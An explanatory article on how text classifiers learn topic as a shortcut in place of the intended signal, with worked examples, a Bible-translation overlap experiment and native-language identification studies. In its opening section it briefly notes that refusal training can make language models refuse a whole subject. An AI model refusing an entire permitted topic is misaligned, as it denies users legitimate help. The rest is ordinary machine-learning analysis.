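# Topic as a shortcut: how text models learn the subject matter instead of the intended signal, and how training data can prevent it

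## What a topical shortcut is and why ordinary testing misses it

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or formal and informal writing. Developers collect texts that already carry the right label, and a learning procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The program can come to rely on any regularity in the collection that helps with the match, including regularities the developers never noticed. Subject matter is a common one, and a program that relies on it instead of the intended signal has learned a topical shortcut. For example, if most of the formal texts in a collection concern politics and most of the informal ones concern sport, a program can sort the collection well by telling politics from sport, but it will then mistake a casual remark about an election for formal writing. Large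 language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also learn topical shortcuts, for instance when training meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests teaches it to refuse a whole subject.

### The terms

The *target signal* is the property that developers want the model to detect. For a formality classifier, it is formality. *Topic* is what a text is about, such as an election or a football match. *Genre* is the kind of text, defined by its purpose and form. A match report and an interview with the goalkeeper can share a topic but differ in genre.

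People find these properties harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label the genre and topic of each of 9,124 English sentences from eleven kinds of source. The majority vote matched the true source for 68% of single sentences and 81% of five-sentence passages. The annotators agreed only moderately on ten broad topics, scoring about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Topic labels used to balance a dataset are likely to be of roughly that quality.

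A *topical confound* is a topic that co-occurs with a label in the training data but is not the signal the model is meant to learn, as politics co-occurs with formality above. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used, such as the word "parliament" as a sign of formality. A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one topic, such as informal texts on politics. *Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on, as when a classifier trained on newspaper articles is applied to forum posts.

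Whether topic is a nuisance depends on what the classifier is for. A newsroom that routes articles to the politics or sports desk wants only topic. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* with photographs of land birds and water birds. The background is a distraction for someone sorting by the bird's features but the relevant evidence for someone sorting by habitat. The line between content and style also depends on the purpose. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) notes that sentiment counts as content if content means what a text is about, but that content can also be defined to suit the application.

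The origin of the link between topic and label also matters. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that exist in the world (water birds appear on water more often) from those that careless data collection creates. If a link exists in the world and will continue to hold wherever the classifier is used, ignoring topic lowers accuracy, so the argument against using a topical cue depends on expecting the link to break.

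### A thousand texts

A hypothetical dataset has 500 formal and 500 informal texts. Of the formal texts, 450 are about politics and 50 are about sport, and the informal texts have the reverse split. A classifier can use two cues, topic and style, to predict whether a text is formal. Topic gives the right label for 900 of the 1,000 texts. Style gives the right label 80% of the time in each of the four combinations of label and topic, so its errors are independent of topic given the label.

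Cues like these combine by adding their log-odds. The odds are the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The odds that a text on politics is formal are 450 to 50, or 9 to 1, so the topic adds ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in favour of "formal". The odds that a style reading is right are 4 to 1, so it adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in favour of whichever label it indicates. When a text on politics reads as informal, the sum is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, which still favours "formal".

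Counting the texts gives the same answer. Of the 500 politics texts, 130 read as informal, but 90 of these are actually formal and only 40 are informal, so "formal" is still the best guess for all 130. By symmetry, "informal" is the best guess for every sport text. Style changes the best predictor's confidence but never its answer. The best predictor that can be built from the two cues on this collection is therefore a topic detector, and a model can learn it without any fault in the learning procedure.

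| Rule | Same mix as in training | Topic independent of label | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor on the training data (follows topic) | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Style alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Average accuracy doesn't show where the errors are. In the training mix, the topic follower misclassifies every informal text on politics and every formal text on sport. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%, compared with 80% for style alone.

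Developers normally test a classifier on a random held-out split, a part of the collection that they set aside before training. If they set aside 200 texts, about 90 will be formal texts on politics, 90 informal texts on sport, 10 informal texts on politics, and 10 formal texts on sport. The topic follower gets about 180 right and the style reader about 160, so a developer who keeps the model with the better score will keep the one that relies on the shortcut. A larger held-out set would only measure the topic follower's 90% accuracy more precisely, because it would have the same association between content and label. *Style or Content?* (2026) points out that a test that preserves this association can give a high score to a model that never learned style.

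Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, documents a real case in a corpus of about 45,000 news articles that researchers often use to build fake-news detectors. The genuine and fake articles have no subject tags in common, so a classifier that sees only the tag gets every article right. Verma removed the tags, the news agency's name and the duplicates, then trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the remaining text. On a random split, it reached an F1 score of 0.999. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fakes that the model flags. When Verma instead trained the model on some subjects and tested it on others, it scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training subjects but 0.259 on articles from the new subjects.

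Part of that fall occurred because only 12% of the articles on the new subjects were fake, against 46% in the random split, and such a change lowers F1 by itself. With the proportions matched, DistilBERT scored 0.689, while a simple word-counting model scored 0.943. The word-counting model had done slightly worse than DistilBERT on the random split, so the ordinary test ranked the two in the wrong order. The subject tags also correlate with publisher and house style, so these figures reflect several cues, not topic alone. The held-out score did not reveal the influence of any of them.

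### Why topic can win without being the better predictor

Suppose topic and style each predicted the label correctly 80% of the time. Whenever they conflicted, their evidence would cancel out, and statistics alone would give no reason to follow one over the other. Neural networks still favour one, and fairly predictably it is the simpler one. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested it on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. In one experiment, a network had one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Scrambling all 249 complex features left its performance perfect, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes a similarly regular order of preference among equally valid image cues, with colour ahead of orientation.

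In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. Earlier work tended to mix the two. They generated artificial data with two features and amplified one of them. When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With 64-fold amplification, they still over-relied on it when it was right only 85% of the time, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little of this bias.

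*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression to study how much data it takes to get past a simple cue. Writing down a rule p takes L(p) bits, and each of the N training examples takes another D(p) bits on average to encode what the rule fails to predict. An ideal learner picks the rule with the smallest total, L(p) + N × D(p). With few examples, L(p) makes up most of the total, so the learner picks the rule that takes fewer bits to write down. As an invented example, if a style rule takes 1,000 more bits to write down than a topic rule but 0.1 fewer bits per text, the learner switches to the style rule at 10,000 texts.

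In the thousand-text example, though, topic predicts better than style, so more data in the same proportions would never make the model switch to style. Marty and colleagues conclude more generally that, with enough data, the ideal learner adopts whichever rule best predicts the training distribution, even if that rule fails elsewhere. They tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, so it is only a guide for text.

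Topic is the likely counterpart of colour partly because it is repeated throughout a text. An article about an election indicates its subject in dozens of words, and Hermann and colleagues count repetition among the things that raise availability. Verma's corpus was so redundant that after Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the strongest weights, a linear classifier still scored 0.926, down from 0.981, though the repeated cue in that corpus was house style at least as much as topic.

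The order in which a model learns may add to the effect. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), summarising earlier work, notes that networks tend to fit smooth, slowly varying functions early in training. A rule that adds up weights for topical words is about as simple as a text classifier's rule can be, so we can infer, though not confirm, that models learn topic early. If they do, the texts they already classify correctly by topic leave little error for learning style to reduce.

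Most text classifiers now start from a language model that has already processed a great deal of text, and this pretraining affects which features they rely on. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues found that further training makes such models rely on the features that are easiest to extract after pretraining, even when those features are less predictive. Cruz, Pona and colleagues built on this result in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) and found the same pattern when they trained GPT-2, an early language model, by reward. The harder the target was to extract, the more counterexamples the model needed before it stopped following the false cue. Counterexamples had to make up 1% of the training prompts in one task, 5% in another, and 50% in a task that required counting whitespace.

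Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, measured how strongly topic shapes the embeddings that pretrained models produce. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts get nearby embeddings. The researchers took 73 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which retells one incident on a bus in many styles, and 73 of Félix Fénéon's three-line news items, which cover many subjects in one style. They had GPT-4o rewrite both sets to add texts on one topic in one style and on many topics in many styles. They then measured how widely each set's embeddings scattered around their centre in twelve models. Fénéon's many topics scattered more than Queneau's many styles in nine models for French and eleven for English. Style had a less regular effect. In English, six models placed versions of the bus story closer together when their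 styles varied than when they shared one style. The sets are small and the distances come from a two-dimensional projection, but projections to five and ten dimensions gave weaker results in the same direction.

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence, testing 40 models on 96 datasets that reward sensitivity to style. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the top five models on the standard benchmark for general-purpose embeddings, scored 34.7 out of 100. A plain count of function words such as "the" and "you" scored 36.5, and the best style-specific model scored 50.8. But DeBERTa-v3-large, a pretrained model not tuned for embeddings, scored 48.7. So models still represent style after pretraining, but lose much of it when their embeddings are tuned for similarity of meaning.

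A confound between topic and label in the data does not prove that a model uses topic. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 prompts containing sixteen examples in which sentiment and topic predicted the label equally well. For instance, positive film reviews had one label and negative restaurant reviews had the other. On texts where the cues conflicted, such as praise for a restaurant, both versions strongly favoured sentiment. However, learning from a prompt differs somewhat from training because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and sentiment may be the more available cue for these models.

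### Decorrelation and coverage

Training data can have two separate problems with topic. Topic may predict the label, or the data may lack topics that the model will be used on.

*Decorrelation* means arranging the data so that topic no longer predicts the label. With 250 texts in each of the four groups, the odds that a text on politics is formal are 1 to 1, so topic contributes ln 1 = 0 and style decides every case. Developers can achieve this balance by dropping examples from the large groups or giving more weight to those from the small groups. In the example, style already decides the cases where the two conflict once topic's odds fall below 4 to 1. Experiments on Bible translations measure how actual classifiers respond as the overlap changes gradually.

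*Coverage* is how many of the topics or kinds of text encountered in use also appear in the training data. The balanced thousand examples cover only politics and sport, so a model that learns to recognize informality from football chat may not recognize it in recipes. A collection with fifty topics, each 90% formal or 90% informal, has broad coverage, but a model can still use each topic as a shortcut for guessing formality.

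Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measure both failures on a scale from 0 to 1. *Correlation shift* applies to features that occur both in training and in use. It is half the total change in the label probabilities, weighted by how common each feature is in the two settings. *Diversity shift* is half the total probability of the features that occur in only one setting. For the thousand texts, making topic independent of the label gives a correlation shift of 0.4 and reversing the link gives 0.8, with a diversity shift of 0 both times. Replacing every text with one about cooking gives a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0. Ye and colleagues then compared ordinary training with methods designed for distribution shift, using image datasets dominated by one shift or the other. Most of these methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift, so a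 method that corrects a false correlation won't necessarily help with unfamiliar topics.

Researchers use three kinds of test to expose a topical shortcut. In a *new-topic test*, they train the model on some topics and score it on others, as Verma did. Of the three, this test is closest to using a classifier on new material, but a low score may reflect poor coverage, a shortcut, or both.

A *reversed-topic test* keeps the same topics but reverses their link to the labels. In the worked example, a model that follows topic falls towards 10%, while a model that reads style stays at 80%. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) built such tests for BERT, an older pretrained model, in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. In one test, BERT had to rate a beer's palate from its review. The higher the rating, the more often the researchers added a passage about aroma rather than one about appearance. BERT scored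 78.8% with the link intact and 66.4% with it reversed. In an emotion task with an added sentence naming either a country or a city, its score dropped from 91.5% to 33.7%.

A *topic-only baseline* is a model that sees only the topic. Its score shows how much of a result topic could explain, which is 90% for the thousand texts and all of it for Verma's subject tags. The baseline can also reveal when the topics in a new-topic test aren't really new. *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of authorship research, cites a model built only from content words that scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on a benchmark labelled "cross-topic". A high baseline shows that a model could use the shortcut, but finding out whether a particular model does requires the reversed-topic test.

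## Bible translations: changing the overlap between content and label by degrees

The thousand texts in the worked example had one fixed mix of topic and label. Testing how a real classifier responds as the mix changes requires texts whose content stays the same while the label varies. English Bible translations fit well because they all cover the same verses in different words. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model from 2019, to identify which translation a passage came from, and varied how many passages the translations had in common. The target signal is the translation's style, and the possible shortcut is the passage's content.

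Liu and colleagues' two-class experiment used the American Standard Version of 1901 and the Darby Bible of 1890, which are hard to tell apart. At the start of Genesis, the earth is "waste and void" in the American Standard Version and "waste and empty" in Darby. *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible* (Carlson, Riddell and Rockmore, 2018) compared translations with BLEU, a measure of shared wording on which identical texts score 100. These two scored about 56, while the Bible in Basic English scored about 12 against Young's Literal Translation. Liu and colleagues wanted a subtle difference, so they excluded near-duplicates and versions with conspicuously archaic or simplified language. Style is therefore a faint cue here, and a model is more likely to rely on content than it would be if the two classes were the King James Version and a modern paraphrase.

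### Building a dataset with a chosen overlap

Liu and colleagues define the overlap as

α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

where C is the identity of the passage and S is the translation. H(S), the *entropy* of S, is the uncertainty about the translation before one knows anything about the text. With two equally common translations it is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(C;S), the *mutual information*, is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows which passage it is, without seeing how it is worded. The fraction is the share of the answer that content gives away, and α is the share that it leaves open.

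Suppose each translation contributes ten passages, six that appear in both translations and four that appear in only one. That makes 20 rows of data, 12 of them from shared passages. A shared passage could come from either translation, so knowing the passage leaves the full bit of uncertainty about the source. In the other 8 rows, the passage identifies the translation and no uncertainty remains. On average 12/20 = 0.6 bits remain, so content removes 0.4 bits and α = 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6. When the sets are the same size, as they are here, α is the share of each translation's passages that the other also has.

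| α | Shared passages | Exclusive passages per translation | Rows | Distinct passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At α = 1 the dataset consists only of *matched pairs*, which are pairs of examples with the same content and different labels. In the real experiment, each passage was five consecutive verses. The Bible has over 31,000 verses, which gave about 6,200 passages. Liu and colleagues used 80% of them for training. They trained classifiers at six levels of overlap and tested each one at all six, repeating everything with three random seeds.

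### What each step of overlap buys

The figures below are the average accuracies, in per cent, for the two translations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training overlap | Test 0 | Test 0.2 | Test 0.4 | Test 0.6 | Test 0.8 | Test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9 | 82.2 | 63.8 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| 0.2 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.5 | 82.8 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
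| 0.6 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| 1 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 86.7 |

The classifier trained with zero overlap scores 55.3%, barely better than guessing, when every test passage appears in both translations. The classifier trained at full overlap scores between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of test overlap. A developer who tested each classifier only on data with the same overlap as its training data would miss this difference. Those scores fall from 94.9% to 86.7% as overlap rises, so the zero-overlap classifier would look best.

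The last column is the cleanest measure of the effect of overlap, because content carries no information about the label there. Raising the overlap from 0 to 0.2 adds about 10 points, as does raising it from 0.2 to 0.4. The next two steps add 6 and 5 points, and the final step from 0.8 to 1 adds nothing. So a fifth of the passages in each translation could remain exclusive to it with no measurable loss.

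In the thousand-text example, the best predictor switched from topic to style at a single point. The rise is gradual here, probably because content fully reveals the label of passages exclusive to one label but doesn't help with shared passages. A classifier can use content for the exclusive passages and style for the shared ones, and as the shared portion grows, it trains on more examples that require style.

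Liu and colleagues summarise the asymmetry in the table as a *higher-overlap advantage*. For any two levels, they take the accuracy of the classifier trained at the higher level and tested at the lower, and subtract the accuracy of the classifier trained at the lower level and tested at the higher. For levels 0 and 1 this is 87.4 − 55.3 = 32.1 points. The average over all pairs of levels is 15.4 points with two translations, and 8.5, 11.7 and 12.7 points with three, four and five. They report p < 0.001 in every case. This overstates the certainty, because the 45 differences in each test reuse the same 18 classifiers and so aren't independent, but the effect is large enough that this hardly matters. With two translations, the only pair of levels without an average advantage is 0.8 and 1.

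The zero-overlap classifier did better at full overlap when more translations were added. With five, it scored 96.0% on matching data and 52.1% at full overlap, where guessing would score 20%, so it had learned a fair amount of style as well as the shortcut. One likely reason is that the third translation, the World English Bible, is in modern English and is easier to distinguish from the older ones.

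### Memorised passages or learned topic

A classifier can infer an exclusive passage's label from its content only if it has seen that passage, or something like it, with the same label. Liu and colleagues split the passages into training, validation and test sets before building any of the overlaps. No test passage therefore appears in the training data in either translation, so the classifier can't have reached 94.9% by recognising memorised passages.

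The zero-overlap classifier's scores clearly differed between tests, which is puzzling if the exclusive passages were divided between the translations at random. Stories about David would then be as common in one translation as in the other, so the content of an unseen passage would reveal nothing about its translation, and the classifier would have scored about the same on every test.

How they assigned the passages probably explains this. They went through the list in order, gave the first block to one translation and the next block to the other, and then drew the shared passages at random from what was left. If the list follows the order of the Bible, then with zero overlap the American Standard Version gets roughly everything from Genesis to the Psalms, and Darby gets the rest. A new passage about Moses would then resemble training passages that all came from the American Standard Version,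 and one about Paul would resemble passages that all came from Darby.

This reading can be checked against the published accuracies. Suppose a classifier ignores style and has learned only to label the first half of the Bible American Standard and the second half Darby. In a test at overlap 0.4, the first 30% of the list belongs to the American Standard Version alone, the next 30% to Darby alone, and the shared passages come from the last 40%. The classifier gets all of the first block right but only a third of the second, because the other two thirds still lie in the first half of the Bible. On shared passages it is right half the time. The exclusive blocks supply 30% of the rows each and the shared passages 40%, so its accuracy is 30 + 10 + 20 = 60%. The second row below gives the same calculation for every overlap level. The third row shows what a classifier that relies on content would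 score if the exclusive passages always kept the labels it had learned for them.

| Test overlap | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the half of the Bible (calculated) | 100 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Follows content, labels never move (calculated) | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Zero-overlap classifier (measured) | 94.9 | 82.2 | 63.8 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 55.3 |

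The measured figures stay within about six points of the first calculation but fall as much as 16 points below the second. This is good evidence that the classifier had learned which part of the Bible a passage comes from, which is topic in a broad sense, rather than memorising the text.

"Topic in a broad sense" covers names, subjects and genres, such as laws, royal chronicles and letters, all of which change between Genesis and Revelation. Some of the cues may also be very local. The labels could carry over as they did only if the test passages came from all over the Bible, so many of them must be close to training passages from the same chapter, and a name that occurs in a single story could be enough to identify where they come from. In their own corpus, Carlson and colleagues held out whole books, such as Judges and Hebrews, so that the test text would not be too similar to the training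 text. Holding out whole books here would show how much of the 94.9% depends on cues confined to one book.

The sequential dealing also affects how to read the middle of the accuracy table. When the zero-overlap classifier is tested at 0.4 overlap, some passages that look like its American Standard training material carry the Darby label. Part of its fall to 63.8% therefore comes from a reversed link between content and label, which hurts accuracy more than a weakened link would. The advantage of higher overlap is an average that includes many such cells, so it is somewhat inflated. The full-overlap column is unaffected.

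### How much content the classifier retains

Liu and colleagues also examined the 256 numbers that each classifier computes from a passage and uses to predict its translation. They froze the classifier, collected these numbers for the same passages in two translations, and trained a *probe*, a small model that reads another model's internal activations. Their probe had two linear maps, one per translation, that shrink the 256 numbers to 64. Training pulled the two versions of a passage together and pushed different passages apart. The researchers then measured how often a passage's nearest neighbour in the other translation was the same passage. A high score means the classifier's numbers still identify the content.

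The probe found the right match more than 70% of the time when the classifier had trained at zero overlap, and less than 10% of the time when it had trained at full overlap. Some information about content remained even at full overlap, since guessing among the several hundred candidate passages would succeed well under 1% of the time. Liu and colleagues also trained fresh probes at regular points during the classifier's training and found that this information declined gradually. RoBERTa already encodes a good deal of information about content after pretraining. With full overlap, that information doesn't help predict the label, and further training removes it. Stopping training early will therefore probably leave more of it in the model.

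A successful probe is weak evidence that a classifier relies on the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing neural networks' internals, notes that a representation can hold information that later computation never uses, and that a low probe score can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it. For the zero-overlap classifier, the drop to 55.3% provides evidence that it did use the information.

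The probe also needs much more information than the shortcut does, because it has to identify a single passage, while a classifier using the shortcut only has to tell one half of the Bible from the other. At every level of overlap, more than 94% of the variation in the 256 numbers lay along one direction, which can't hold enough detail to tell hundreds of passages apart reliably. Most of the information the probe uses must be in the remaining few per cent, and the classifier may make little use of it.

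### Shared passages and balanced topics

The formula for α counts shared passages and does not measure whether topics overlap. If Liu and colleagues had shuffled the list of passages before dividing it between the translations, a dataset with no shared passages would still have had α = 0, but each translation would have received a similar mix of kings, psalms and letters, so topic would no longer have predicted the label. This condition would be the most useful addition to the experiment because it would separate the benefit of balanced topics from any further benefit of seeing the same passage in both styles. The distinction matters in practice because few collections contain parallel versions of the same text. Authorship researchers, for example, can mix topics within each author's training texts but can rarely find two authors who wrote the same text.

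For ordinary collections, where each text occurs once, α is always 0 if C stands for the individual text. It becomes informative if C stands for topic instead. In the thousand-text example, a text about politics is 90% likely to be formal, so knowing the topic leaves 0.47 of the original bit of uncertainty about the label, and α = 0.47. With 250 texts in each group, α is 1. But α would still be 0.47 if the link were reversed and political texts were only 10% likely to be formal, so a model can learn opposite shortcuts from two datasets with the same α.

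Because the number of rows is fixed, raising the overlap also reduces the number of distinct passages in the training set. With two translations, that number falls from about 5,000 at zero overlap to about 2,500 at full overlap, and with five translations it falls to about 1,000. The full-overlap classifier still transferred better, so a greater variety of passages can't explain its success. Having fewer passages may still have limited it, since with five translations it reached only 79.2% on matching data. Overlap and variety change together in this design, so we can't tell how much better the classifier would have done with the full range of passages. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of distinct passages would answer that.

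All the test passages come from the same book as the training passages, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer to unfamiliar topics. It also uses only one model and one corpus, and the amount of overlap needed varies even within that corpus. At a training overlap of 0.6, the classifier for three translations came within 2 points of the full-overlap classifier when both were tested on fully shared content, while the classifiers for two, four and five translations were about 5 points below theirs.

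## Native-language identification: country names in place of grammar

People who write in a second language carry over habits from their first. A Russian speaker may leave out "the", because Russian has no articles, and an Italian may write "sensible" for "sensitive", because the Italian word is *sensibile*. Native-language identification is the task of guessing a writer's first language, usually from English text, and these carried-over habits are the target signal. Teachers can use it to tailor feedback, and forensic linguists can use it to narrow down who wrote an anonymous message.

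Unlike Bible translations, English texts by writers with different native languages rarely share the same content, and many writers discuss their own country. A classifier can label a text "Swedish" because it contains the word "Stockholm", without having learned anything about how Swedes write English.

### Reddit posts by speakers of ten languages

Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this shortcut in *Topics to Avoid*, using Reddit posts by people whose first languages were English and nine other European languages. Nicholls and Alperin (2025) explain in *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models* that users of some forums display a country tag beside their name, and the corpus's compilers took the main language of that country as the writer's first language. The label therefore really identifies a country, and someone who displays a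 Finnish tag in a forum about Europe will often be there to discuss Finland.

Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network on about 260,000 posts from Europe-related forums, with equal numbers for each language. Its accuracy was 52.5% on new posts from those forums and 25.7% on posts from unrelated forums, where guessing would give 10%.

Poor coverage alone could explain the fall, so the researchers looked for the words that best indicated each label. Nearly all were place names, nationalities and politicians. The Finnish list included "helsinki", "nokia" and "sauna", and the French list "sarkozy" and "macron". They then replaced these words in the test posts with placeholders. Replacing the top 20 cut accuracy from 52.5% to 32.8% on the Europe forums and from 25.7% to 21.0% on the others. Replacing the top 200 cut it to 28.5% and 18.7%.

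The placeholder probably caused some of that drop, because it never appeared in the training data. When Kumar and colleagues masked the top 20 words in the training posts too, the retrained network scored 38.7% on the Europe forums. By that measure, the words accounted for about 14 points there rather than 20, which is still a third of the original network's margin over guessing.

### Training a network to discard topic

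Masking, which researchers also apply to translated text, deletes only the words on a list, so a post that loses "Helsinki" may still mention a Finnish town that is not on the list. Kumar and colleagues instead tried to remove topic from the network's internal representation. Statistical adjustment can correct for a labelled confound, but nobody had labelled the topics of these posts, so the researchers first had to estimate them.

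They first gave every word a *log-odds score* for each language, which compares the word's odds of appearing in posts by speakers of that language with its odds in everyone else's posts. As an invented example, if "sauna" made up 30 of every 100,000 words written by Finns and 1 of every 100,000 written by others, its score for Finnish would be about ln 30 ≈ 3.4. Their version also accounts for how common a word is overall, which stops rare words from getting extreme scores by chance.

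From these scores they built a *topic distribution* for each post, a set of ten numbers that add up to 1. For a post with words w₁ to wₙ, the share that goes to language y is

t(y) ∝ p(w₁|y) × p(w₂|y) × … × p(wₙ|y), with p(w|y) ∝ σ(score of w for y)

where σ is a function that squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. It turns a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 3.4 into 0.97. A post full of Finnish place names gets almost all its weight on Finnish, and a post about cooking pasta might spread its weight more widely.

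The network has two parts. An *encoder* turns the post into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicts the language from that list. After training both parts in the ordinary way, Kumar and colleagues alternated between two steps:

1. They froze the encoder and trained an *adversary*, a second small network, to predict the topic distribution from the encoder's numbers.
2. They froze the adversary and trained the encoder and classifier together. The training rewarded correct predictions of the language, and it also rewarded numbers from which the adversary could produce only a uniform answer, 10% for each language.

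Training against a single adversary did not remove the topic information. At the end of every second step, the adversary's output was uniform, as intended, but as soon as the researchers retrained the adversary, it predicted the topics accurately again. The encoder had only changed how it represented the topics, in a way the old adversary couldn't detect.

To solve this, they trained a new adversary in each round and kept all the earlier ones. At each step of training the encoder, they picked one adversary from this pool at random. The encoder could no longer satisfy the training by switching back and forth between a few encodings, because an encoding that had failed against one adversary would fail again whenever that adversary was picked. This makes it harder for the encoder to retain topic, but a network outside the pool might still detect it.

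### What the remedy achieved

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Reddit and on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. Speakers of eleven languages wrote the essays, each in response to one of eight questions, or *prompts*. The researchers split the data in eight ways, each time leaving a different prompt out of training and using it to test the model on a new topic.

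They compared their method with three others. One was a linear classifier that used only function words, sentence length and sequences of parts of speech. Another, *gradient reversal*, trains the encoder and adversary at the same time and flips the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder. The third kept the alternating steps but took its topics from LDA, a standard technique that finds, without using the labels, groups of words that tend to occur together. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

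| Method | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, new prompt | Reddit, Europe forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 62.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 25.7 |
| Linear, style features only | 55.3 | 50.9 | 21.2 | 18.5 |
| Gradient reversal | 12.7 | 13.6 | 22.5 | 15.7 |
| Alternating, LDA topics | 59.1 | 50.1 | 46.2 | 21.9 |
| Alternating, log-odds topics | 61.9 | 60.4 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

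On the essays, the log-odds method beat the ordinary network by 2.1 points on new prompts and did almost as well on familiar ones. But the eight tests together contain only 1,100 essays, so the gain amounts to about 23 essays and could be due to chance.

On Reddit, the remedy scored 2.8 points below the ordinary network on the unrelated forums, a difference of about 900 posts out of 32,000. Kumar and colleagues emphasise that it was the best of the methods that discard topic. It probably did worse than the ordinary network because topic and label were still linked on those forums, though more weakly, so place names still helped. Finns presumably mention Finland more than other people do even when they are discussing football, and masking the top 20 words lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on those forums by 4.7 points.

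The method did reduce the network's dependence on the words it targeted. Masking the top 20 words lowered the treated network's score on the Europe forums by 10 points, compared with 20 for the ordinary network. With the top 200 words masked, the treated network scored 31.9% against the ordinary network's 28.5% on the Europe forums, and 20.4% against 18.7% on the others. It would therefore be the better choice for text where place names are absent or misleading.

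### Evidence that disappears with the topic

A more basic problem is that the log-odds scores come from the labels, so any word that one group uses unusually often will score highly, whatever the reason. The German list contains "also" among the names of politicians and regions. The German word "also" means "so", and a German who overuses "also" in English may be showing the influence that the classifier should detect, but the method treats the word as topic, as it does "merkel".

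The circularity extends beyond a few stray words because the ten "topics" are the ten languages, which makes the topic distribution a rough guess at the label. To the extent that the guess is right, an encoder that predicts the language well must also help the adversary predict the topics. LDA avoids this because it doesn't use the labels, but the LDA version did worse on every test, and Kumar and colleagues point out that LDA topics can contain first-language markers too.

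When Kumar and colleagues retrained networks on masked posts, performance fell from 38.7% with 20 words masked to 34.7% with 200. They suggest that the longer word lists removed some real evidence of native language.

They ranked words by the average weight the network's attention mechanism gave them. Countries and nationalities topped the list in the ordinary network, while words such as "the", "in", "to" and "of" topped it in the treated one. Learners find articles and prepositions hard, so their use of these words could plausibly reveal their first language. However, a second ranking of the treated network's words, by how strongly each affected the prediction, still had "greece", "romania" and "finland" near the top alongside "the" and "of". Both rankings describe what the treated network kept, but they don't measure how much genuine evidence it lost.

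In *The Power of Character N-grams in Native Language Identification* (2017), Kulmizev, Blankers and colleagues guarded against this loss by masking only correct spellings of the words typical of each essay prompt, because a misspelling may reflect the writer's first language. This precaution works only for evidence that shows in the spelling, so it would not have preserved "also".

### Giving every group the same questions

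The other approach is to prevent the confound when collecting the data. *TOEFL11* (Blanchard, Tetreault and colleagues, 2013) describes a corpus designed for this task, with 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007. There are 1,100 essays for each of eleven first languages, spread as evenly as possible over eight prompts.

Most earlier work had used the International Corpus of Learner English, in which essay topics and character encodings varied with the writer's native language, giving classifiers cues that had nothing to do with the writer's English. In *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization*, Malmasi and Dras (2017) describe a system that other researchers trained on that corpus. With seven languages to choose from, it scored 90.1% on essays from the same corpus and 26.6% on TOEFL11 essays. Topic is only one of several differences between the two corpora, but the system's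 accuracy on the first clearly did not predict its accuracy on the second.

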